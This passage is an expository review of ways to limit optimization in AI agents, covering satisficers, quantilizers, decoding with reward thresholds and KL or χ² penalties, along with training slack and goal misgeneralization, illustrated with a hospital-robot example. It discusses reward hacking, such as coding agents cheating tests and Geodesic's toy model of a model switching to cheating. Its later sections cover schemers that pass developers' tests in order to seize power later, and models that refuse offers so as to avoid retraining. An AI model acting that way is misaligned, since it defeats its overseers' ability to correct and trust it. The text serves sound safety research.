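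Measuring more than one quantity helps here. The hospital can count entries into the operating area separately and set an aspiration of at most 0.01 per trip. Every policy that meets the aspiration then averages at most one entry per 100 trips, and the designer doesn't have to work out a penalty. This works only for harms that the designer thought to measure.

An upper limit partly answers Armstrong. A maximizer would normally overshoot the target, so creating one for certain does not meet the aspiration. But the limit applies to the expected total, so if some extreme plan returned 1,000, the robot could follow it on 0.9% of trips, stay put otherwise and average exactly 9.0.

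Aiming for a target utility does not avoid the problem Turner and Tadepalli identify either. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that aims for a utility of exactly 5 survives under four of the six goals and dies under two, just like a maximizer. But the theorem covers only agents that choose using expected utility alone. An agent with safety criteria that use other information, such as how much an action would change its surroundings, need not show the same tendency. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria meant to make behaviour more conservative, but describe them as heuristic. To guarantee safety, the designer would still have to show that every policy the criteria can select is acceptable.

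### Setting and adjusting the threshold

Recent work has returned to Simon's question of how an agent should adjust its aspiration level. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. At each step it takes the option with the highest value of

$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S),$$

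where ρ is the share of past trials spent on the option, r̄ is its average reward so far and S is the aspiration level.

Suppose the agent has spent 90% of its trials on option A, with an average reward of 0.4, and 10% on option B, with an average of 0.3. If the target S is 0.35, the scores are 0.045 for A and −0.005 for B, so the agent stays with A. If S is 0.5, the scores are −0.09 and −0.02, so it switches to B. The agent stays with its familiar option when it is meeting its target and tries neglected options when it is not.

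If no option can reach the threshold S, the agent never stops exploring. A robot of this kind with a target of 10.5 would keep returning to whichever plans it had tried least, including the shortcut. Setting an ambitious threshold is therefore not a safe way to narrow the set of policies an agent may choose. In simulations, adjusting S based on the evidence reduced the total reward lost.

Shinriki and colleagues define the optimal level as halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best options. Only the best option then qualifies, so satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. For the robot this level is 9.95, but to set it there a designer must already know the returns of the main corridor and the shortcut.

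The economist Reinhard Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation describes how people revise their targets from one period to the next, but it leaves open where the first targets come from. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) argues that engineers can settle this for AI agents in the harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The paper also discusses Rosenfeld and Kraus's (2009) analysis of 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two optimization problems. The programs often changed their satisficing threshold during the search.

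An agent that can lower its own threshold can expand the set of policies it accepts. If the robot's threshold may drop from 9.5 to 9.0 after a few failed searches, the designer has to check that every policy scoring at least 9.0 is acceptable.

### Satisficing in language models

A language model usually has to meet several standards at once, and its designers may want to maximize only one of them. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. SITAlign is applied while the model generates text and doesn't require retraining.

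To test whether a threshold makes sense, the researchers generated responses with Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used a reward model to score their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. They concluded that keeping the score above −12 is enough.

At each point in a response, SITAlign chooses the probabilities π of the next token by solving

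$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_{\text{help}}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{0}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_{\text{harmless}}] \ge t.$$

Here each Q is the expected final score after adding a given token, and the original model π₀ is the reference policy for the KL penalty. The solution is again a softmax, now over a weighted sum of the two scores. The weight on harmlessness is zero if the response would meet the threshold anyway. An exact calculation at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign considers ten likely tokens, estimates their scores by sampling completions, and uses an approximate formula for the weight.

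The researchers compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted mix of the rewards. GPT-4 judged whether each method's responses were at least as helpful as a baseline's. On a dataset of safety-related prompts, SITAlign's responses met this standard 22.3% more often, while also meeting the harmlessness threshold. In a test with a threshold on humour instead, the improvement was about 10%. Multi-objective decoding scored higher on harmlessness and humour. Raising SITAlign's threshold improved those scores slightly at first, then had little effect, and made the responses less helpful.

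These results show that a threshold can trade off two goals better than a weighted sum, but they are weaker evidence of safety. GPT-4 judged some of the responses that score above −12 to be harmful. The constraint also applies to the expected score, so a policy with an even chance of scoring −2 or −22 meets a threshold of −12. And because GPT-4 both validated the threshold and judged the results, any blind spot it has would affect both.

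SITAlign is also not a satisficer in Armstrong's sense, because it still maximizes helpfulness. If the helpfulness reward overrates a bad response that passes the harmlessness test, only the KL penalty discourages the model from producing it. The researchers leave open whether satisficing can reduce this kind of over-optimization.

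## When only most good-enough policies are acceptable: quantilizers and limits on optimization

Sometimes a designer can't make every near-optimal policy acceptable. The reward may leave out something nobody knows how to measure, or there may be too many kinds of bad policy to penalize. A weaker goal is for the agent to rarely pick an unacceptable policy. A quantilizer achieves this by choosing at random among the better examples of behaviour that people already trust. A satisficer does not, because nothing limits how often it picks a bad policy that meets its threshold.

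### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over behaviours, such as the routes that human porters take through the hospital. It ranks the behaviours by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. At q = 1 it imitates the porters, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the behaviours that porters sometimes show.

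Inside the top fraction, the quantilizer Q chooses each behaviour a with probability γ(a)/q, or less if the behaviour straddles the cut-off. Everything else has probability zero. No behaviour becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

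MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution at q = 0.1, and at most 100 times at q = 0.01. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

Suppose porters take the shortcut through the operating area on 1% of trips, the main corridor on 49% and the back corridor on 50%. A faulty reward scores these routes 11, 10 and 9. Their true values to the hospital are −20, 10 and 9.

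| q | Trips by the shortcut | Average score under the faulty reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 9.51 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 10.02 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.10 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 or less | 100% | 11.00 | −20 |

At q = 0.5 the robot does better than the porters, because it avoids the slower corridor and takes the shortcut only twice as often as they do. At q = 0.1 it takes the shortcut on 10% of trips, while a maximizer takes it every time. The best q depends on how harmful the shortcut is, which the designer may not know. If a trip by the shortcut were worth −90, imitating the porters would average 8.5, while q = 0.5 would average only 8.0.

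The score under the faulty reward keeps rising while the true value collapses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this danger by comparing the quantile to a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

If a share δ of trusted behaviour is unacceptable, a quantilizer behaves unacceptably with probability at most δ/q. This bound has the same form as the earlier ε/Δ bound but requires no margin in the reward. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer will take the shortcut on at most 1% of trips if the hospital's porters take it on no more than 0.1% of theirs.

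A quantilizer has the highest expected reward of any rule with the same bound on harm. If a rule gave some behaviour a more than γ(a)/q probability, a harm that occurred only under that behaviour would break the bound. With every probability capped at γ(a)/q, a rule maximises expected reward by starting with the best-scoring behaviours and giving each as much probability as its cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

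In a rough version that is easy to build, the agent draws n behaviours from the trusted distribution and carries out the one with the highest score. A behaviour can be chosen only if it is drawn, so it is at most n times as likely as under the trusted distribution. With ten draws, the robot takes the shortcut on 9.6% of trips.

Quantilizers also partly address Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. If people would build one with probability one in a million, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 would do so with probability at most one in 10,000.

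### What the trusted distribution has to supply

*Embedded Agency* points out that a designer can trust a distribution without trusting every behaviour in it, just as a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple is probably fine. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The usual suggestion is a model trained to imitate people. If the model sometimes does something no person would do, the quantilizer can make that mistake up to 1/q times as often.

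The average harm of trusted behaviour can also be higher than it looks. Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 100 units of good and the other half 100 units of harm, so that on average they seem neutral. If the harmful half happens to score higher on its reward, a quantilizer at q = 0.5 does 100 units of harm and no good. The bound doesn't prevent this, because it allows twice the trusted distribution's average harm, which is 50 units. Taylor recognized this weakness, according to MIRI.

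Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee survives. He splits the true value of an action into the written reward U and a hidden part I. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the hidden part averages at least −k over them. If the hidden part never exceeds c for any action, then a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

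$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With k = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 3 if the reward never underrates an action (c = 0). If the reward can underrate an action by up to 1 (c = 1), the limit rises to 12, because hidden benefits in some demonstrations can offset larger hidden costs in others. If the hidden part has no upper limit, a quantilizer with q < 1 can lose the guarantee. Carey proves that either imitation or full optimization then gives the best guarantee if the hidden part has a lower limit, and that only imitation has a guarantee if the hidden part has neither limit.

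He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards:

- **Mountain Car.** A car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the reward is how far right it is.
- **Hopper.** A simulated body has to travel forward without falling, but the reward is how far it leans forward.
- **Video Pinball.** The reward is the game score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The designer wants a high score without this trick.

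The maximizers exploited the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers had higher true performance. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The theory assumes an agent that samples exactly from the top fraction, whereas these agents were neural networks trained on a limited number of human games. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximizing a bad reward, but give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

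### Repeated decisions

The bound covers one choice. If the robot quantilizes again at every decision, the factors can multiply.

Suppose an infection spreads only if someone leaves a certain door open three nights in a row, and porters leave it open on 1% of nights, independently. The chance that they leave it open on any three consecutive nights is one in a million. A robot whose reward favours open doors, and which quantilizes each night separately at q = 0.1, leaves the door open on 10% of nights. The chance of three open nights in a row is then one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than with the porters. If the robot instead quantilized over plans for all three nights at q = 0.1, the chance would be at most one in 100,000.

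Making the choices separately is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice. For example, if every open door did the same damage, quantilizing each night would multiply the total damage by at most ten. But a designer who wrongly assumes that harm is additive loses this guarantee.

Quantilizing whole plans restores the guarantee but makes optimization much weaker. To keep the overall factor at 10 over 1,000 separate decisions, the robot would need q = 0.9977 each time, so it could discard only the worst 0.23% of its options.

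### Setting the strength from the proxy's reliability

A designer can choose q by measuring how far to trust the proxy reward. Let g(a) be the proxy's score for a behaviour and f(a) its true value, and suppose the two differ by at most k on average over the trusted distribution. The size of the error is never negative, so the quantilizer bound applies to it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[g] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

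Lowering q raises the first term but also raises the possible error, so the designer picks the q that maximizes the right-hand side. If the scores of trusted behaviour are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the top fraction q averages 10 − 5q, and the best choice is q = √(k/5) if k is at most 5.

| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed true value | Guarantee from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
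| 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.95 |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

If the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

Unlike the earlier tolerance rule, this guarantee depends only on the average error over trusted behaviour, which a designer can estimate from examples held back from training. A small average error guarantees little for a maximizer, as Fluri and colleagues showed, but it is enough for a quantilizer. The earlier reward model that was wrong only in the operating area had an average error of 0.005. If trips are equally long, a robot that quantilizes whole trips at q = 0.1 can raise this to at most 0.05.

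In a more general version, the agent has a probability distribution over possible true rewards and a limit on how badly that distribution predicts the true reward on average. It then chooses the mixture of policies that does best under the least favourable reward the limit allows. This mixture is often a quantilizer. But if the estimates for the highest-scoring policies are too noisy, the mixture leaves out those policies as well as the low-scoring ones, which an ordinary quantilizer never does.

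This approach still depends on the trusted data, because the measured error doesn't cover situations that never occur there. A loose limit on the error also lowers performance unnecessarily. If the limit overstates the error ninefold, the q in the example above comes out three times too large. Finding the best mixture is itself a hard optimization problem for any realistic set of policies.

Penalties raise the same issue. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies an agent that subtracts λ times an overseer's warning signal from each action's score. Let B be the largest score advantage of any action over a safe baseline action, and κ the weakest signal for any harmful action. If the baseline gets no signal and wins ties, λ = B/κ is enough to make the agent avoid every harmful action. For example, if B = 5 and κ = 0.5, λ = 10 is enough.

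That result covers only the best action. An action within ε of the best can still be harmful unless λ exceeds (B + ε)/κ, which is 11 at ε = 0.5. In either case, if the overseer misses a single kind of harm, κ is zero and no λ is large enough.

### Which errors a limit protects against

Nearly every way of keeping an agent close to trusted behaviour gives the best worst-case result for *some* set of possible reward errors, so a proof that a method is optimal in this sense is a weak reason to use it. The choice of method should depend on whether the errors it protects against resemble the reward's actual errors.

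The KL penalty used in training language models, for example, is sensitive to the size of an error in the reward. It multiplies the trusted probability of each behaviour by exp(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 1, the robot takes the shortcut on 4% of trips if the faulty reward gives the shortcut a score of 11, but would take it on 99.7% if a worse fault raised that score to 20. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 takes the shortcut on 10% of trips in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of behaviours by score.

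*Correlated Proxies* proposes another penalty, based on the χ² divergence between the occupancy measures of the agent and a reference policy:

$$\chi^2(\mu^{\pi}\,\|\,\mu^{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\mu^{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

with both measures scaled to sum to 1. The divergence grows quickly if the agent often does something that the reference policy rarely does.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this into an explicit worst-case problem. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the proxy over the states and actions the reference policy visits. An imagined adversary then picks the worst true reward with that correlation, and the agent chooses the policy that does best against it. If m is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference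 policy's average, its improvement in true reward is at least

$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}.$$

The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The formula holds only for policies that limit themselves to actions the reference policy sometimes takes, because the adversary can make the reward for any other action arbitrarily low.

If we treat the three routes as actions in a single state and the porters as the reference policy, the policy that maximizes this bound takes the shortcut on about 4% of trips for any ρ between 0 and 0.98, and on every trip when ρ is above 0.98. A designer who overestimates the correlation can therefore lose the protection abruptly. The assumption fails in this example anyway, since the actual correlation is about −0.12 when the shortcut is worth −20. It is negative because one rare and very harmful route outweighs the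 agreement on the other two.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the one from *Correlated Proxies* in five simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gardening grid and training a language model on human feedback. Their method had better worst-case returns and competitive true and proxy returns. In the traffic and pandemic settings, they also sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. Their method's returns across these samples were generally higher on average and varied less.

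The method optimizes the worst case directly, so its advantage on that measure is expected. Its competitive true returns are better evidence, because they show that the extra caution did not reduce performance much. But these returns exclude runs in which a policy did things the reference policy never did, where reward hacking is hardest to rule out. The frequency of such runs is reported separately. Part of the improvement also came from more training for the estimate of how far the agent had moved from the reference policy. The older method did better, and strayed less, once its estimate received this extra training.

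A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and waiting time. This assumption rules out implausible worst cases and shows the designer which feature an adversary would exploit. This version was the most robust when the features were right, but it performed worse when the true reward depended on a feature missing from training. In the hospital example, sterility is such a feature.

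### How much information a safe reward needs

The case for limiting optimization would be weaker if designers could write better rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that writing such rewards for a sufficiently capable agent can require a prohibitive amount of information. They consider "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the reward exactly.

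In their simplest case, each conceivable outcome is safe with probability p, independently of the others, and attainable with probability a. The designer writes the reward before knowing which outcomes are attainable. One can picture the outcomes sorted at random into 1/a groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will take the highest-scoring outcome in that group, so the reward has to put a safe outcome at the top of most groups. To reach a safe outcome with probability v, the reward must carry at least

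$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. The general theorem has the same form. There v is the value below which performance counts as catastrophic, and an upper estimate of what the agent achieves by maximizing an arbitrary reward takes the place of p.

A designer who wants every near-optimal policy to be safe needs at least as much information. The bound does not cover the earlier construction that rewards an agent for following one known good policy, because that reward depends on actions as well as outcomes.

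The size of the bound depends heavily on p and a. With p = 1%, a = one in a million and v = 0.5, it is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, which is log₂(1/p). If 1% of outcomes are safe, that is fewer than 7 bits. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger numbers for a coding agent, suggesting that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the reward may need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound does not depend on the length of a full description, and identifying a safe outcome would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

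The more important weakness is the main theorem's assumption that the values of outcomes are independent, so that learning one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. A real reward model generalizes, so once it has learned that contaminating one operating theatre is bad, it can probably infer the same about the next. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which all outcomes within a known group have the same value. They still treat the values of different groups as independent, and they leave other kinds of generalization to future work. Both theorems also assume that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good. The results are best read as identifying conditions that would make a safe reward infeasible, without establishing that those conditions hold.

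Their other main result concerns a limited agent, which starts from a uniform distribution P₀ over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The agent then maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from P₀, so a larger λ means stronger optimization. They prove that if the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ at which the agent does better than by following P₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Where the first theorem also applies, fully optimizing the same proxy would be catastrophic, so limited optimization does better than either no optimization or full optimization.

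This guarantees only that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist. For small λ, the true value changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true value under the starting distribution. If we start from the porters' habits, that covariance is −0.19 for the robot's faulty reward, so even slight optimization of this kind lowers the true value. With the same reward, the quantilizer at q = 0.5 did better than the porters, so the form of the limit matters as well as its strength.

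Marklund and colleagues note that developers already limit optimization by penalizing distance from a base model and by stopping training early. They also suggest updating the reward while the agent works, so that the designer doesn't have to foresee everything. Their theorems cover only a reward fixed in advance.

### The cost in performance

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) doubt that satisficers and quantilizers are worth using. These designs weaken the agent's planning and execution in harmless tasks as much as in dangerous ones, so Shah and colleagues expect a significant loss of performance.

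The objection is strongest where an AI system would be most valuable. Suppose one in a million plans that people would try leads to a cure for some disease. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 finds such a plan with probability at most one in 100,000. To find one half the time, q would have to be at most two in a million, and the bound would then allow 500,000 times the harm of the trusted distribution. A developer under competitive pressure would be tempted to lower q.

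For routine work the loss can be small. In the example with evenly spread scores, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 averages 9.5 out of 10. Setting q according to the proxy's reliability also weakens the objection, because the agent then optimizes hard where the reward is well tested and holds back elsewhere. But designers must then measure that reliability, and they have the least data on new kinds of task.

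Shah and colleagues judge the downsides of limiting optimization without measuring them. They call for more empirical research and say that most methods for limiting optimization are untested in frontier systems. The exception they name is myopic training with approval, which limits how far ahead the agent has an incentive to plan. An overseer scores each step by how sensible it looks, and rewards from later outcomes do not affect earlier steps. In one experiment, a coding agent wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training gives such an agent a reason to write tests that are easy to cheat. With myopic training, writing a weak test earns no reward from the code that later passes it, and the overseer has no reason to rate the test highly.

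This kind of limit lets the agent optimize hard within each step, so it avoids the uniform weakening that Shah and colleagues object to. But an agent trained this way may miss good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognize. The limit also gives no bound like the quantilizer's 1/q. If the overseer overrates a harmful step, the agent still has an incentive to take it.

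## How slack in training affects which behaviour is learned

A training run produces only one policy from the near-optimal set, and which one depends partly on how hard training pushes towards the maximum reward. A quantilizer's designer sets this pressure directly by choosing q. In ordinary training, it is a side effect of other choices, such as how long to train and on how much data.

### Low and high slack

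In *On “slack” in training*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "slack" to mean the room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. The essay is part of *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later.

Suppose a model could have earned more reward with the abilities it has. When slack is low, this is a strong reason to think that training would not have produced that model, but when slack is high, it is a weak one. Carlsmith compares low slack to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind in making profits, and high slack to a firm where employees can drink martinis at lunch as long as they sometimes make some money.

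For example, a model trained to help scientists might instead learn general curiosity, which would sometimes lead it away from the scientists' questions and lower its reward. Training would probably correct this if slack were low, but might not if slack were high.

Slack is a property of the training process, whereas the designer chooses the tolerance ε. A model's total shortfall includes both slack and the reward it isn't capable of earning, so a weak model can fall far short of the best return even with no slack. Low slack therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained policy is near-optimal.

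Carlsmith has no precise definition of slack and warns that the idea could be misleading. He guesses that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows. He also thinks developers could plausibly control slack, for example by training longer and on more data.

### When small differences in reward matter

A simple model shows how the length of training can affect slack. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. The weights are a softmax of adjustable numbers ηᵢ, and training changes these numbers in the direction that raises the mixture's average reward R̄ fastest:

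$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

A policy with above-average reward gains weight, and it gains weight faster if it is already common. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that with unlimited training, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward goes to zero.

How long this takes depends on the difference in reward. Solving the equation for two policies whose rewards differ by Δ shows that the worse one takes about 13/Δ units of training time to fall from 90% of the mixture to 10%. Suppose the hospital robot starts out taking the shortcut through the operating area on 90% of trips. The main corridor's reward is higher by 0.1, so the shortcut's share falls to 10% after about 133 units. If the difference were only 0.001, the same fall would take about 13,300 units, and stopping after 1,000 would leave the share at 88%.

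Several arguments about which goals a model will learn depend on differences this small. Carlsmith discusses "schemers", models that perform well in training to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. If this takes ten of the 10,000 steps of computation available for each input, it uses 0.1% of the model's computing power. But a schemer's goal may take fewer parameters to store. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, so the saving is at most 0.0001% of them.

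Carlsmith's best guess is that the extra reasoning matters more, which would count against schemers. But Carlsmith adds that either argument works only if training is sensitive to such differences. Both effects could be smaller than the effect of stopping training slightly earlier or giving the model more space for written reasoning. In that case, our expectations should depend on how likely each kind of model seemed before we considered these arguments.

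Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward, training keeps increasing the lead of whichever starts with more weight, as long as some other policy earns less.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) applies the same equation to a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat on all of them, so honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to solve tasks honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Once only these two policies remain, cheating takes about 270 units of training time to rise from 1% to 50% of attempts, or about 2,500 if it starts at 0.1%. Starting with less cheating therefore delays the switch in this model but doesn't prevent it.

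Real training estimates the direction of each update from a limited sample of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, a few early samples of cheating could lead a run to cheating even when the exact equation predicted honest work over the same period. Conversely, a model that never tries cheating can't receive reward for it. Geodesic presents these simulations as an aid to intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way.

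### Whether less slack is safer

Carlsmith leans towards less slack, because it gives developers more confidence about what kind of model they will get. For example, the faulty reward scores the robot's shortcut 11, the main corridor 10 and the back corridor 9. With almost no slack, training produces a robot that takes the shortcut, and anyone who examines the reward carefully can predict this. With a slack of 2, training could produce a robot that takes any of the three routes. The hospital might get a robot that uses the main corridor, but would have less reason to expect any particular result.

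Slack allows a model to depart from the behaviour that earns the most reward, but it is no reason to expect that the departure will be towards honesty. Some people hope that a model will learn to be honest even though human raters will sometimes reward dishonest or manipulative answers, which Carlsmith considers wishful thinking.

Carlsmith mentions a possible reply, that "just be honest" may be a simpler or more natural policy than the alternatives. To please raters with false answers, a model has to track what they believe and which errors they would notice. Many people also seem to settle on honesty even though it doesn't always benefit them. Carlsmith remains wary of this argument too.

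The reply works only if honesty's initial advantage is large compared with the training pressure against it. Suppose an honest policy is initially 100 times as likely as one that tells raters what they want to hear. If training multiplies the relative odds of the dishonest policy by 10, the honest policy is still ten times as likely. If it multiplies them by 10,000, the dishonest policy becomes 100 times as likely. A quantilizer's designer knows the trusted distribution and limits any increase in probability to a factor of 1/q, but a developer who relies on slack usually knows neither the initial odds nor how much training will change them.

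### Slack and coverage

Even training with no slack can leave a model's behaviour in new situations undetermined. In Carlsmith's example, a model earns reward for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects in its training environments. A model that collects anything gold then earns as much as one that collects only coins, so training can't separate them, however hard it pushes towards maximum reward. A high-slack process would also allow models that collect fewer coins, perhaps because they sometimes pursue red objects.

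Developers could tell the two goals apart by adding an environment where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins, and rewarding only the coins. Carlsmith calls this mundane adversarial training, meaning training on varied situations chosen to separate the intended goal from similar ones. It improves coverage, the range of situations in which developers check the model's behaviour during training.

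The problem of unvisited states recurs here because an agent in use meets situations that its training left out. If it meets these in addition to the training situations, the policies that are optimal in training include every policy that is optimal in use and many that are not. To prove that every near-optimal policy is acceptable, a designer therefore has to measure return over the situations the agent will meet in use.

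Slack and coverage interact when revealing situations are rare but not absent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, this mouse is near-optimal in training.

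If α is 1%, for example, the policy's average loss in training is at most 0.01. But if the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes it faces in use, and going to the corner loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average loss in use is more than 0.72. The rarer the revealing situations are in training, the smaller the slack must be to rule out the wrong goal, and if they never occur, reducing the slack doesn't help.

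Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the mazes where the mouse does worst. They call the mouse's shortfall in a maze its regret, and minimize the largest regret over all mazes. In their main model the mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze, and at most ε on average over any mix of mazes it later meets.

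This is close to requiring near-optimality from every starting state. But the guarantee covers only mazes the designer can generate, and it depends on the reward being correct in the unusual ones. If the training environments could never contain gold cupcakes, minimizing the largest regret would not distinguish between the two gold-collecting models either.

### The behavioral selection model

We need some idea of why a model behaved well in training to predict how it will act where training did not check it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motivations would lead to their own reinforcement. They describe a model's behaviour as the product of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence what it does. Training strengthens a pattern when the actions it leads to earn reward. A motivation is a pattern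 that favours actions expected to bring about some result. They use the term to predict behaviour and do not claim that a model contains separate parts for beliefs and desires.

Their main tool is a causal graph. For a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a score from a reward model, a simplified version is

$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests passed and reward-model score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in use} \to \text{long-term results}.$$

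"Influence in use" means that the pattern still affects the model's behaviour after release. To judge how well a motivation fits the training process, we ask what actions it would lead to and how much those actions would increase its influence in use. Three families of motivation can fit about as well as possible:

| Family | What it pursues | What might make it likely | Behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|
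| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence in use for its own sake | One goal covers every task, with little extra reasoning | Probably keeps doing what would earn reward or keep it in use |
| Schemers | A long-term result that influence would help bring about | Very many long-term goals lead to the same strategy | Tries to gain power when it can |
| Kludges | Many narrow targets that together earn full reward | Specialized habits are fast and reliable | Depends on the targets, and may resemble training |

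The motivation the developers intended may fit less well than any of these. If one of the coding agent's tests is wrong, an agent that cares only about writing correct code will fail that test, while an agent in any of the three families would write whatever code passes it.

These families can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. For example, suppose developers honestly offered a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward would accept, while one that seeks influence once deployed would refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it. OpenAI measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers.

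Developers also test models and retrain those that fail. A test like this one can expose a reward-seeker, but a schemer has a reason to pass it. Repeated testing might therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

### What decides between equally rewarded motivations

If several motivations fit equally well, the outcome depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning all the factors other than reward that make some patterns more likely than others. They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a prior probability. They don't expect even dangerously capable models to behave in the way that earns the most reward, because training won't optimize their behaviour that hard. For example, many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

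One argument for expecting schemers is that there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, so more of the candidate motivations lead to scheming. A commenter objected that such counting arguments are invalid unless they account for which patterns neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound, because a large number of candidates makes scheming likely only if their combined probability is large.

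Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. A schemer must keep some machinery that lets it stop pursuing reward when another strategy serves its goal better. If that machinery never affects what the model does in training, it may degrade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

The intended motivation might also have a high prior, because developers can describe it explicitly to the model, and a model trained on human writing already has a concept of it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that reward constrains a model's reasons for acting even less than its actions. Developers may therefore be able to encourage good reasons without blocking any rewarded action, which would make training less likely to undo their work. The essay acknowledges that such methods might change only the motives a model states, not those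 that drive its behaviour.

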